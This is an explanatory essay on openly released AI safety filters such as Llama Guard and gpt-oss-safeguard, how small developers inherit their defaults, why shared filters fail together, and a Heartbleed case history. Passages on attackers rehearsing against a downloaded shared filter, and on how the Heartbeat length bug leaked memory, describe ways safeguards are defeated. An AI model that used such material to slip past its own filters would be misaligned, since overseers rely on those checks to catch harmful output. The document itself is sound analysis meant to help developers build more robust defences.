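# When one AI developer's released safeguards become the standard for everyone downstream

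## What a released safeguard is and how it reaches smaller developers

A released safeguard is a safety tool, policy text or dataset that its maker lets others use for free, either by downloading it or by reaching it over a network. Large AI companies such as Meta, OpenAI and NVIDIA publish them, and much smaller companies can build them into chatbots, games, tutoring programs and forums. The upstream developer makes and releases the safeguard, and the downstream developer builds it into a product, often with permission to change it. A default is a setting or component that a developer gets without making a choice, such as any part of the safeguard that the downstream developer leaves unchanged.

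A downstream developer who keeps a safeguard's defaults also keeps the upstream developer's decisions about what is harmful, such as which sentences about dieting are harmful and which are not, perhaps without ever having looked at them. If enough developers keep the same defaults, a few people at one company end up making those decisions for users who have never dealt with that company.

### Kinds of released safeguard

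The simplest released safeguard is a word list, a file of terms that a program compares with each piece of text. It costs almost nothing to run but ignores context. In 1996, for example, residents of Scunthorpe in England could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because its profanity filter caught four letters inside the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

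A preference dataset records which of several model answers human raters preferred. Developers train models on it or reuse parts of it for other purposes, as *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) did with Anthropic's data on harmlessness. A hosted scoring service runs on its maker's computers, and the developer sends in text and gets scores back. OpenAI's Moderation API returns a probability for each of eleven categories, and Google's Perspective API similarly scores online comments for toxicity. The developer has no copy of the model and so cannot retrain it.

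A guard model is an AI model that labels the inputs or outputs of another system as acceptable or not. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is one that anyone can download. Some guard models need a policy text to work from, such as OpenAI's rules for teenage users, published in March 2026. Released safeguards also include agent runtimes, which are programs inside which AI agents carry out their actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for instance, confines the agent to a sealed-off environment and denies every permission the developer has not granted.

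### How a guard model works

Llama Guard is an ordinary language model with extra training to judge whether messages in a conversation are safe. For each check, the program around the chatbot assembles a single text with four parts: a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the conversation itself, and the required format of the answer. The guard model continues this text with "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the numbers of the violated categories on a new line. Since a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, a developer can use the probability of "unsafe" as a score and choose to block at 0.5 or only at 0.9. The surrounding program determines what happens next, such as a refusal, a warning, or a note to a human reviewer.

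The position of the filter also matters. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which describes Meta's 2025 version, filtering the user's message catches unsafe content before the chatbot answers, while filtering the reply gives the chatbot a chance to respond safely to an unsafe question. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering the input reduced violations more than filtering the output did, but it also increased refusals more.

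The line between safe and unsafe comes from labelled examples. Inan and colleagues took only the opening user messages from Anthropic's dataset and had one of Meta's own models write new replies, some compliant and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, then labelled 13,997 pairs of message and reply under six categories. The categories were very uneven in size, with 3,915 messages under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm. Training took only 500 steps on a single machine.

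Llama Guard scored 0.945 on user messages in Meta's test set, while OpenAI's Moderation API scored 0.764. The measure combines how many flags are right with how many unsafe texts the model catches, and a perfect score is 1. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher, at 0.856 to Llama Guard's 0.847. Each tool did better than the other on the test that followed its own maker's rules, so a guard model's high score partly measures its agreement with a particular policy.

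Llama Guard 4 sorts unsafe content into fourteen categories, thirteen of them based on a list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. If a user asks how to make a bomb, it returns "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons. Meta set these categories when it trained the model.

OpenAI took the other approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, released on 29 October 2025 in two sizes, of roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts it with classifiers like the Moderation API, which never receive the policy itself. Those classifiers infer a boundary from thousands of examples that people have labelled under the policy, so changing a rule means retraining. Each time it is used, gpt-oss-safeguard takes in both the content and a policy prompt, the written rules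 that tell a guard model what to flag. It writes out a chain of reasoning about how the rules apply and then gives a verdict, and the developer can change a rule by editing the prompt. LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) includes a template with the usual parts of such a prompt: definitions of key terms, lists of what does and does not violate the policy, and a few labelled examples of each.

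The reasoning that allows this flexibility takes time and computing power, and OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The released models are also somewhat weaker than Safety Reasoner, the in-house OpenAI tool they derive from. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and got credit only if every label was right. Safety Reasoner labeled everything correctly 52.2% of the time, the larger released model 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. On two public tests, the gap was two points or less.

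The two designs overlap more than their makers' descriptions suggest. Llama Guard also accepts unfamiliar categories in its input, and its score on OpenAI's test set rose from 0.837 to 0.872 when Inan and colleagues supplied OpenAI's categories with a few examples. PolicyLM, a small model introduced in October 2026, takes the developer's own policy and is still fast enough for live chat, according to Ponak and colleagues. A model without fixed categories may still have leanings from its training. One project described in ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* aimed to measure them by giving gpt-oss-safeguard controversial statements without a policy.

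### The teen safety policies of March 2026

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard through ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit. McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* puts ROOST's funding at $27 million. ROOST also maintains its own free moderation software, and its *Safety for Everyone* names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of one of its tools. The nonprofit runs a forum, the ROOST Model Community, for people who work with open safety models.

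A guard model that accepts any policy still needs somebody to write one. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI published a set for teenagers, announced in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). It covers six risk areas:

- graphic violent content
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
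- age-restricted goods and services

Two outside organisations, the child-safety advocacy group Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on what to cover, how to structure the prompts and which borderline cases to consider. The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* reported that, at the time of the release, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

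OpenAI said it released the files through the ROOST Model Community, but they are in OpenAI's own account on the code-hosting site GitHub. The community has a notice pointing to them, *OpenAI's Teen Safety Policy Pack*, by the user ludovic-openai. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the material, including commercially, and the accompanying guide, OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, adds a usage policy. Each of the six policies comes with a matching set of test examples. In the guide, OpenAI asks developers to adapt the prompts to their product and to rerun the tests before they ship a change.

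OpenAI called the policies a starting point, not a guarantee of teen safety, and said they "do not reflect the full extent of OpenAI's internal policies or safeguards". OpenAI's own products also have parental controls and age prediction, and its *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists further measures for its video app Sora, such as keeping teenagers' accounts out of adults' recommendations and switching off infinite scroll by default. A policy prompt cannot do any of this. The rules also differ. The passage on minors in OpenAI's *Usage policies* closely parallels the six areas but also names graphic self-harm, for which the pack has no separate policy.

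### Four routes into other products

A downstream developer may copy a safeguard by downloading the model or pasting the policy text into its own code, and it then keeps that copy. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents it as a benefit that nobody can ever withdraw gpt-oss-safeguard. But this also means nobody can recall copies already in use, so if OpenAI later corrects a policy, the old wording stays in every product whose developer does not fetch the new version.

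A developer can also call the safeguard as a dependency, a component that somebody else maintains and that the product relies on each time it runs. The University of California, San Diego offers gpt-oss-safeguard to its developers this way. The example in Triton AI's documentation, *Safety and security*, uses a one-sentence policy that forbids requests for credentials or secret keys. The program sends this policy with the message "Send me the production API key" and expects the model to return a violation in the category "secrets". Mozilla.ai distributes a software library that wraps the same model, and its documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, lists the smaller version as the default. When products share a dependency, a correction or a mistake in it can reach all of them at once.

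A third route is through training data, where a safeguard shapes a model without being part of the product. A developer runs a guard model or a word list over its data, removes or labels whatever is flagged, and trains on the rest. Developers also reuse datasets. Meta took the opening messages for Llama Guard from Anthropic's data, and later reused training data from Llama Guard 3 for Llama Guard 4. Inspecting the finished product won't reveal the original component, so this kind of spread is hard to measure.

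Lastly, a safeguard can serve as a template for new rules. After working on the teen policies, everyone.ai wrote its own policy on exclusivity and overreliance, two risks that arise when a young person grows too attached to a chatbot. Llama Guard 4 similarly draws on the MLCommons list. In such cases the wording may change completely, but the way the subject is divided into categories stays the same.

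It is uncertain how far gpt-oss-safeguard has spread by any of these routes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, showed 5,595 downloads of the larger version in one month. That is a modest figure, and we can't tell from downloads whether anyone put the model into a product.

### Why a small team keeps the default

Smaller developers use released safeguards partly to save money. Building a classifier takes thousands of labelled examples and people qualified to label them, whereas the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is free and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. Smaller developers are even shorter of expertise. OpenAI observed that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules, because the work takes knowledge of both the subject and AI. Developers also need systems for handling what a classifier flags. ROOST's *More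 Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) discusses a classifier for child sexual abuse material that OpenAI made available in November 2026, free to approved applicants. To be approved, organisations need a way to review flagged images and report them to the authorities' clearing house. ROOST argues that building such a system has been out of reach for many developers without a full-time safety team, and its free review software, Coop, provides one.

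The maker's reputation probably also affects which safeguard smaller developers choose. ROOST presented gpt-oss-safeguard as a core component of OpenAI's own safety systems, and a founder who has no way to evaluate a guard model may reasonably take that as evidence of quality.

All of these explanations are plausible, but they come mostly from organisations that make or distribute the tools, and none is based on a survey of small developers. The case for sharing is still serious, because without a borrowed safeguard many small teams would realistically have a worse one or none.

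### A homework assistant

Suppose three people build a homework assistant for pupils aged 13 to 17. They install Mozilla.ai's library, keep the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard that comes with it, and paste in OpenAI's six policies. A pupil asks how to lose five kilos before a school dance. The program sends the question to the guard model with the policy on body ideals. The model classifies it as a violation, and the program shows a message that suggests talking to an adult. The setup takes an afternoon and very likely makes the product safer.

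Other people made most of the decisions in that afternoon's work. OpenAI and its advisers chose the six areas. Self-harm doesn't have its own policy, although Llama Guard 4 has a category for it, and no policy covers pupils handing in essays the assistant wrote, which is the risk most specific to this product. OpenAI also decided what counts as a violation in each area. When a pupil pastes in a battlefield scene from a novel on the English syllabus, the policy's wording and examples determine whether it counts as graphic violence. Where the wording is vague, the result depends on the model's training.

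The company also inherits the package's balance between missed harms and false alarms. Through this library, the guard model returns a verdict without a score, so the company has no threshold to adjust and can only rewrite the policy and check the results. In Mozilla.ai's measurements, the model wrongly flagged 10% of harmless requests on one test and 44% on another, OR-Bench, which consists largely of requests that look dangerous but are not. Pupils studying wars, drugs or reproduction will send many such requests. The library's developers also chose to count an unreadable verdict as a violation. If some pupils write in Spanish, the company is relying on an ability that OpenAI did not test in its technical report, where the multilingual evaluation covered chat but not classification under a policy.

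If the three founders edit a policy and rerun the test examples, as OpenAI recommends, they will learn how closely their version agrees with OpenAI's labels. To learn whether it suits their own pupils, they would need examples from those pupils and someone to label them. The founders still have considerable control, since they decide how to respond to a flag, when to involve a human, how to establish a user's age, and whether to add a seventh policy.

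Suppose several hundred companies adopt the same safeguards. If the guard model misses a certain way of asking for something dangerous, it may miss it in all their products at the same time. It is not obvious whether that is worse than having several hundred weaker filters that each miss something different. If one company has rewritten a policy and a child comes to harm, someone has to work out whether the company, OpenAI or no one is responsible. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media welcomed the policies because they "help set a meaningful safety floor", meaning a minimum level of protection across products. Whether developers add to that minimum, or stop there because everyone else has, is a separate question from whether the minimum is any good.

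## Theory: when shared safeguards fail together

Suppose 100 companies each run a chatbot with a filter that misses 5% of harmful requests, and somebody sends the same harmful request to all of them. On average, it gets through in five products. The average is the same whether every company built its own filter or all of them installed the same one, but the distribution of outcomes is very different.

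Filters fail independently if a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by another. If 100 products use independent filters that each have a 5% chance of missing a harmful request, the request almost always gets through in at least one product, but rarely in more than ten. If they all share one such filter, there is a 5% chance that the request gets through in all 100 products, and otherwise they all block it.

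| 100 products, each missing 5% | Independent filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the average) | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Chance that at least one product fails | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 5% |

Real products usually fall somewhere between the two columns. Several companies may run the same guard model with different policies, or different models that learned from the same data. Their failures are then correlated, which means that they occur on the same inputs more often than chance would give. Let N be the number of products, p the share of harmful requests that each one misses, and ρ (rho) the correlation between the failures of any two products, from 0 for independent filters to 1 for identical ones. The variance of the number of failures, which is the square of the standard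 deviation, is

Var = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Because N − 1 multiplies ρ, even a small correlation matters when there are many products. If ρ is 0.1 in the example, a filter misses 14.5% of the requests that a particular other filter missed, instead of 5%, and the standard deviation rises from 2.2 to 7.2.

### Better filters that fail together

The usual argument for sharing is that home-made filters are worse, so assuming equal miss rates is unfair to the shared filter. Suppose the shared filter misses 2% of harmful requests and independent home-made filters miss 10%. Across 100 products, a harmful request then gets through in two on average with the shared filter and in ten with home-made ones. If each failure does the same damage regardless of what happens elsewhere, expected damage is five times lower with the shared filter, and the correlation between failures doesn't matter.

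Some harms grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose harm grows with the square of that number, so that 100 simultaneous failures are 10,000 times as bad as one. The shared filter then causes an average harm of 2% of 10,000, or 200. The home-made filters cause an average harm of 109, which is the variance of the number of failures (9) plus the square of its average (100). The shared filter therefore causes nearly twice the harm on average, although it fails a fifth as often.

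Different miss rates can easily reverse this result. If the home-made filters miss 20%, their average harm rises to 416 and the shared filter is better again. The shared filter is also better if its own miss rate falls below about 1.1%. A company that would otherwise have no filter misses everything, so in a market full of such companies the shared filter is better under either assumption.

Much of what OpenAI's teen policies cover belongs to the simple case, in which the total harm is the sum of the separate harms. If a chatbot encourages a girl to starve herself, the damage to her is the same whether or not other chatbots failed that day. For harms like this, the filter with the lower miss rate is better.

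Variety among filters helps someone who tries one product after another for bomb instructions, because only one filter has to fail. With 100 independent filters that each miss 10% of such requests, at least one product will almost certainly answer, while the shared filter gives this person a 2% chance.

Harm grows faster than the number of failures when the failures overwhelm the same responders or remove the alternatives people would turn to. If a new kind of scam message passes every forum's filter in the same week, moderators, banks and helplines have to deal with all of it at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar danger for AI models themselves, where a fault in one widely used model can spread to health care, finance and education at the same time. A flaw in a shared agent runtime could expose many companies' systems together, as the Heartbleed bug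 in shared encryption code did in 2014.

The arithmetic also assumes a fixed set of harmful requests, but attackers choose theirs. A wording that defeats a shared filter works in 100 products, so attackers have reason to put more effort into finding one, and they can practise unnoticed on a downloaded copy. A popular filter's miss rate may therefore be well above its rate in ordinary tests when the attacks are deliberate.

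### Home-made filters are not independent

So far we have generously assumed that home-made filters fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random test cases, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of them. But several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed together.

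One explanation is that some inputs are harder for every developer to handle. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee showing that this alone makes failures coincide. Suppose two teams build filters with no contact between them. A tenth of harmful requests are hard, perhaps because they use slang or irony, and each filter misses 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. Each filter then misses 5% overall, as before. If their failures were independent, both filters would miss 0.25% of requests. Instead, both miss 1.7%, and ρ is 0.30.

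In the earlier comparison, home-made filters that miss 10% gave an average squared harm of 109 when they failed independently. Correlation of this kind raises that figure, and at a ρ of about 0.10 it reaches 200, the same as for the shared filter that misses 2%. Above that, the shared filter is better even for harms that grow with the square. The case against sharing therefore holds only if the home-made filters are both fairly good and fairly different from each other.

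AI tools probably make separately built filters more alike, since small teams may ask the same few models to write their code or label their examples. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The study varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the entry test. In a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This is worrying for filters, because a phrase like "harmful body ideals" is far vaguer than a rule about radar points. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites evidence that AI models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable.

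### When each developer's choice is bad for all

Each developer picks the filter that looks best for its own product, so no one decides how much filters vary across the market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the example of hiring to study algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. It shows that when each decision-maker picks what looks best for itself, everyone can end up worse off, even without attackers or unusual events.

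In the model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same set of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second has to take the algorithm's second-ranked candidate. Its own recruiters would have given it a separate ranking, and their top candidate might still have been available.

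The result depends on two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on the same list. A firm that goes second then does better with a fresh ranking than with what is left of its rival's.
- The firm that goes second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a poor judge leaves more good people behind.

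Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that each firm will use regardless of what the other does. Yet the firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own recruiters. By the second condition, a firm using recruiters does better if its rival also uses recruiters. Both firms would therefore gain by going back to recruiters together, but neither would gain by going back alone. With a very slightly more accurate algorithm, both firms strictly prefer the algorithm, even though they would still do better if both used recruiters. This result is related to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

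The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, it was about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got an average value of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. Kleinberg and Raghavan also constructed cases in which the loss is large enough to outweigh the gain, so its size depends heavily on the assumptions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

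Much of this may not carry over to filters, because the firms in the model lose by competing for the same people, whereas a chatbot that blocks a message takes nothing away from another. Attackers could still create a similar trap, but only if attacks increase with adoption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies each choose between their own filter and a shared one. Their own filters miss 10%. The shared filter misses 2% plus another 0.1% for every company that uses it, because popular targets attract more attacks. Companies will keep joining until 80 use the shared filter, at which point it also misses 10% and the benefit has disappeared. If only 40 had joined, the average miss rate would have been 8.4% instead of 10%. Companies join anyway because each looks at its own miss rate and ignores the attacks it attracts to the others.

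### Users whom every product turns away

Filters also block harmless requests, and a shared filter may block the same person's requests everywhere it is used. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of this called outcome homogenization. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently, which is the product of their failure rates. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance would give, and a higher ratio means the systems tend to fail the same people.

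If three homework assistants have independent filters that each wrongly block 10% of harmless questions, the rate Mozilla.ai measured for gpt-oss-safeguard on one test, all three block the same question 0.1% of the time. If they share one such filter, this happens 10% of the time, or 100 times as often. This ratio can mislead on its own, because a better shared filter that wrongly blocks only 2% raises it to 2,500, even though all three assistants then block far fewer harmless questions. Bommasani and colleagues designed the ratio to separate overlap from accuracy, so it makes sense only alongside the failure rates.

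They also tested whether shared components increase the overlap. In one set of experiments, they trained models on German loan records and American census data to predict things like a person's credit risk or employment. Some groups of models learned from the same records, and others from separate records drawn from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but sharing records usually raised the ratio. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compares groups could miss it.

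Sharing a ready-made model gave less consistent results. On two tasks using celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch had more overlap than those built on the same large image model, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Among models built on a shared base, retraining the whole base led to less overlap than leaving it unchanged and training a simple classifier on top. A developer who retrains a released guard model may therefore end up with somewhat different blind spots, although only one of the tasks, recognising hate speech, resembled content filtering.

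Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against the charge that it shuts people out. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without one however the firms rank them. A candidate rejected by one firm may also be next on the shared list when another firm chooses. They work through a case with three candidates, two firms and all rankings equally likely. A given candidate is left out in two of the six possible orders with a shared ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs with separate rankings, so the chance is a third either way.

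This defence relies on the number of jobs being fixed, as its authors accept. If every firm instead hired anyone above a fixed score, more people would find work when firms scored applicants in different ways than when they all used the same method. Content filters resemble this second case, because blocking one pupil's question about the Opium Wars doesn't free a place for another pupil's question. The defence therefore doesn't apply to users whom filters wrongly block.

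Variety helps those users only if they can switch to another assistant. A pupil whose school provides a single assistant faces one filter, whatever other schools use. A pupil who can choose among three assistants benefits, but so does someone looking for bomb instructions. If three independent filters each miss 5% of such requests, that person gets an answer from at least one of them about 14% of the time, compared with 5% if the assistants share a filter.

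Variety also means that whether a question gets an answer depends partly on luck. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes controlled variety as desirable where this arbitrariness matters less than the same people losing out everywhere, but adds that the public is sceptical of deliberate randomness in decisions. By that standard, variety makes more sense for questions about dieting or about drugs in history lessons, where false alarms are common and a wrong answer does limited damage, than for questions about weapons.

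Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage from a shared hiring algorithm, since a firm can profit by hiring good candidates whom the algorithm overlooks. A chatbot company could likewise win customers by answering harmless questions that its rivals block. Competition is less likely to fix safeguards that let harmful requests through, because a user who gets a forbidden answer has no reason to complain.

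### Finding and repairing mistakes

Hedden and Raghavan's other argument applies better to filters. They argue that discrimination and other faults may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm makes all the decisions, because the results follow directly from one ranking. When many algorithms interact, it is hard to tell which one caused a bad outcome.

When 100 products share a filter, one good set of tests can check the protection of all of them, and the companies can pool their reports. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of noticing a particular hole in a given month. If every company has its own filter with the same hole, about two of them will find and fix it that month. If all 100 share a filter, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them notices the hole, and a single correction can then protect everyone.

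For this to work, someone has to collect the reports and the correction has to reach the products. Downloaded copies do not update themselves, and an attacker who reads about the correction knows what to try on the old ones. Local changes also weaken the argument, because if half the companies have edited the policy, tests of the original no longer apply to their products.

Some mistakes may also be harder to notice under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture may be that a shared algorithm explores too little. They simulated people who choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one that looks better so far. If everyone sees the same results, an unlucky start can make the whole population abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups that cannot see each other's results are less likely to all make this mistake, and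 in the simulations they identified the better option more often.

Shared safeguards could also hide false alarms. If every product blocks a certain kind of harmless question, no company will see that answering it causes no trouble. A company whose filter allowed the question would find out. But people can also learn this by reviewing a sample of blocked requests, so the objection is mainly a reason to fund such reviews.

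### Combining different filters

Hedden and Raghavan point out that, besides using one shared filter or many separate ones, a developer can combine several algorithms into one that everybody shares. They simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates, where firms saw each candidate's true quality plus random error. Of the three arrangements, sharing a single estimate led to the weakest hires on average. Separate estimates did better, and a shared average of all those estimates did best, because every decision then used all the available information.

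They doubt that this is practical for hiring, since someone would have to collect every recruiter's opinion. It is much easier for content filters, because a developer can download three guard models and run all of them on each message. This takes more computing and may slow the reply, and the developer has to decide what to do when the models disagree.

Suppose that three independent filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and wrongly block 10% of harmless ones. If the product blocks a message when any filter flags it, it misses only about 0.01% of harmful requests but blocks 27% of harmless ones. If it blocks a message only when at least two filters flag it, it misses 0.7% and wrongly blocks 2.8%, which is better than a single filter on both counts. A product could also send messages that only some filters flag to a human reviewer, if it has one.

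These gains shrink quickly when the filters struggle with the same inputs. In the earlier example with hard and easy requests, a majority of three filters still misses 3.7%, compared with 5% for one filter. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a single AI-written program failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, and groups of three that followed the majority failed an average of 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed, but if the failures had been independent, the average would have been less than one failure per group.

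The same reasoning applies to defence in depth, the practice of placing several protections one behind another. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, all ten fail together in one case in ten, and nine of the protections are useless. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often but in the same conditions.

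A developer whose filter misses 5% of harmful requests can benefit more from adding a weaker second filter than a stronger one, if the weaker filter's misses overlap less with the first's. A second filter that misses 15% of harmful requests, independently of the first, lowers the joint miss rate to 0.75%. With a second filter that misses only 4%, all of them requests that the first also misses, the joint rate is 4%.

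How the filters differ therefore matters. Several versions of the same base model may agree because they share a mistake, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how such agreement can look like reliability. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) asks whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input, and explains that retraining the same model several times helps with only some shared errors. A new run may avoid an error caused by chance in the training process, such as random starting values, but every run is likely to fail if the data contain no example of the relevant kind.

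More data is then the only reliable remedy. If a certain way of talking about self-harm appears in one in 1,000 messages, a random sample of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 messages and about 0.1% with 7,000. Meta's training set for the first Llama Guard had 89 messages in its suicide and self-harm category, so three guard models trained on that set would probably share many gaps.

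Filters that work by different methods are more likely to catch each other's misses. Bishop describes later theoretical work by Littlewood and Miller, who showed that failures can coincide even less often than if they were independent, provided that what is hard for one method is easy for the other. Bishop found such cases when measuring programs for a nuclear reactor. One program could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so they were never wrong together. A word list and a guard model might complement each other to a lesser degree. The list could catch a rare slur that the model never learned, and the model could recognise a politely worded threat.

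### Overlap compared with what?

A developer who wants to choose filters with different weaknesses has to measure how much their errors overlap, and the result depends on the baseline used for comparison. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models to about 12,000 harder ones. A simple baseline uses only each model's accuracy. For example, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions, so anything above 68% counts as excess agreement. Measured against baselines based on accuracy, the models agreed far more often than independent models would.

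Jo and colleagues then adjusted for differences in question difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any amount of agreement, so a finding of no monoculture may only mean that the baseline was too flexible.

The choice of models also had a large effect. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but it appeared when they added other companies' models. In a group of similar models, a weakness that all of them share looks like a hard question because no model gets it right, so monoculture is hardest to detect when the models share the most weaknesses.

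Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the baseline on theoretical grounds and checking whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines. For filters, the right baseline depends on the decision. Someone estimating how many products a harmful request could get through should count every joint failure, including those on hard requests, because victims are harmed just as much when the request was hard to catch. A developer deciding whether to add a second filter should set aside the requests that every available filter misses, because no choice of filter will stop them. The test should also include filters built in quite different ways. Otherwise, the blind spots of one family of guard models will look like difficult requests.

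## Case histories: security code that everyone copied

Encryption software has depended on shared components for decades. Mistakes in encryption are easy to make and hard to notice, so most programmers use a library, ready-made code that somebody else maintains. A few free libraries protect a large part of the internet. Researchers can often detect a fault in one of them by sending harmless test messages to servers, so they have good measurements of how far some faults spread and how long repairs took. Such measurements are rare for AI safeguards.

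### Heartbleed: a mistake in the original

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections to websites, mail servers and many other services. At the end of 2011, its developers added a feature called Heartbeat, which lets a computer check that the one at the other end is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with the message's length, and the other sends the same message back.

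OpenSSL never checked a message's stated length against its real length. An attacker could send a single byte and claim to have sent 64,000. The server would return that byte followed by whatever came next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes each time. This could include passwords, other users' messages, or the server's private key, the secret number a website uses to prove its identity. The fix was a single check that discards any message whose stated length is greater than its real length.

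Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that the bug initially exposed between 24% and 55% of secure websites among the million most visited. The range is wide because many sites had already installed the repair by the time of the first full scan. The upper figure comes from sites that still supported Heartbeat and ran a type of web server known to be affected. The lower one counts only sites with other features that arrived in the same release of OpenSSL. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, found Heartbeat switched on at 17.5% of secure sites in general, which had about half a million certificates between them. (A certificate is a document that vouches for a site's key.)

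Hardly any of these websites needed Heartbeat, which its designers intended mainly for a different kind of connection. But OpenSSL included it by default, and an operator who wanted to remove it had to rebuild the library from its source code.

Neel Mehta of Google found the bug on 21 March 2014, two years after the faulty version came out. Google repaired its own servers that day and told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. The security firm Codenomicon found the bug independently on 2 April. A few large companies, including Cloudflare, Akamai and Facebook, knew about it before the public announcement on 7 April, but others with many users of their own, such as Ubuntu and Cisco, did not.

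Only five of the 100 most popular sites were still vulnerable 22 hours after the announcement, and none were after 48 hours. At that point, 11.5% of secure sites in the top million were still vulnerable. This fell to 3.1% by 4 June, with little progress after the first two weeks. Attacks began within a day. Durumeric and colleagues found no earlier attacks in the traffic records of four networks, but those records covered only certain months.

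Installing the repair didn't help if someone had already stolen the private key, so operators also needed to replace their keys. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites that did, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave them no protection.

Three weeks after the announcement, the researchers tested whether direct warnings would help. They emailed half of the network operators who still had vulnerable machines, and the other half later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of the second. In a follow-up survey, all 17 respondents said they had already known about Heartbleed. Their most common explanations were that they didn't control the vulnerable machines or that their own checks had missed them. The experiment left out devices such as printers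 and firewalls, which made up 56% of the machines still vulnerable, because their owners often had no way to install a repair.

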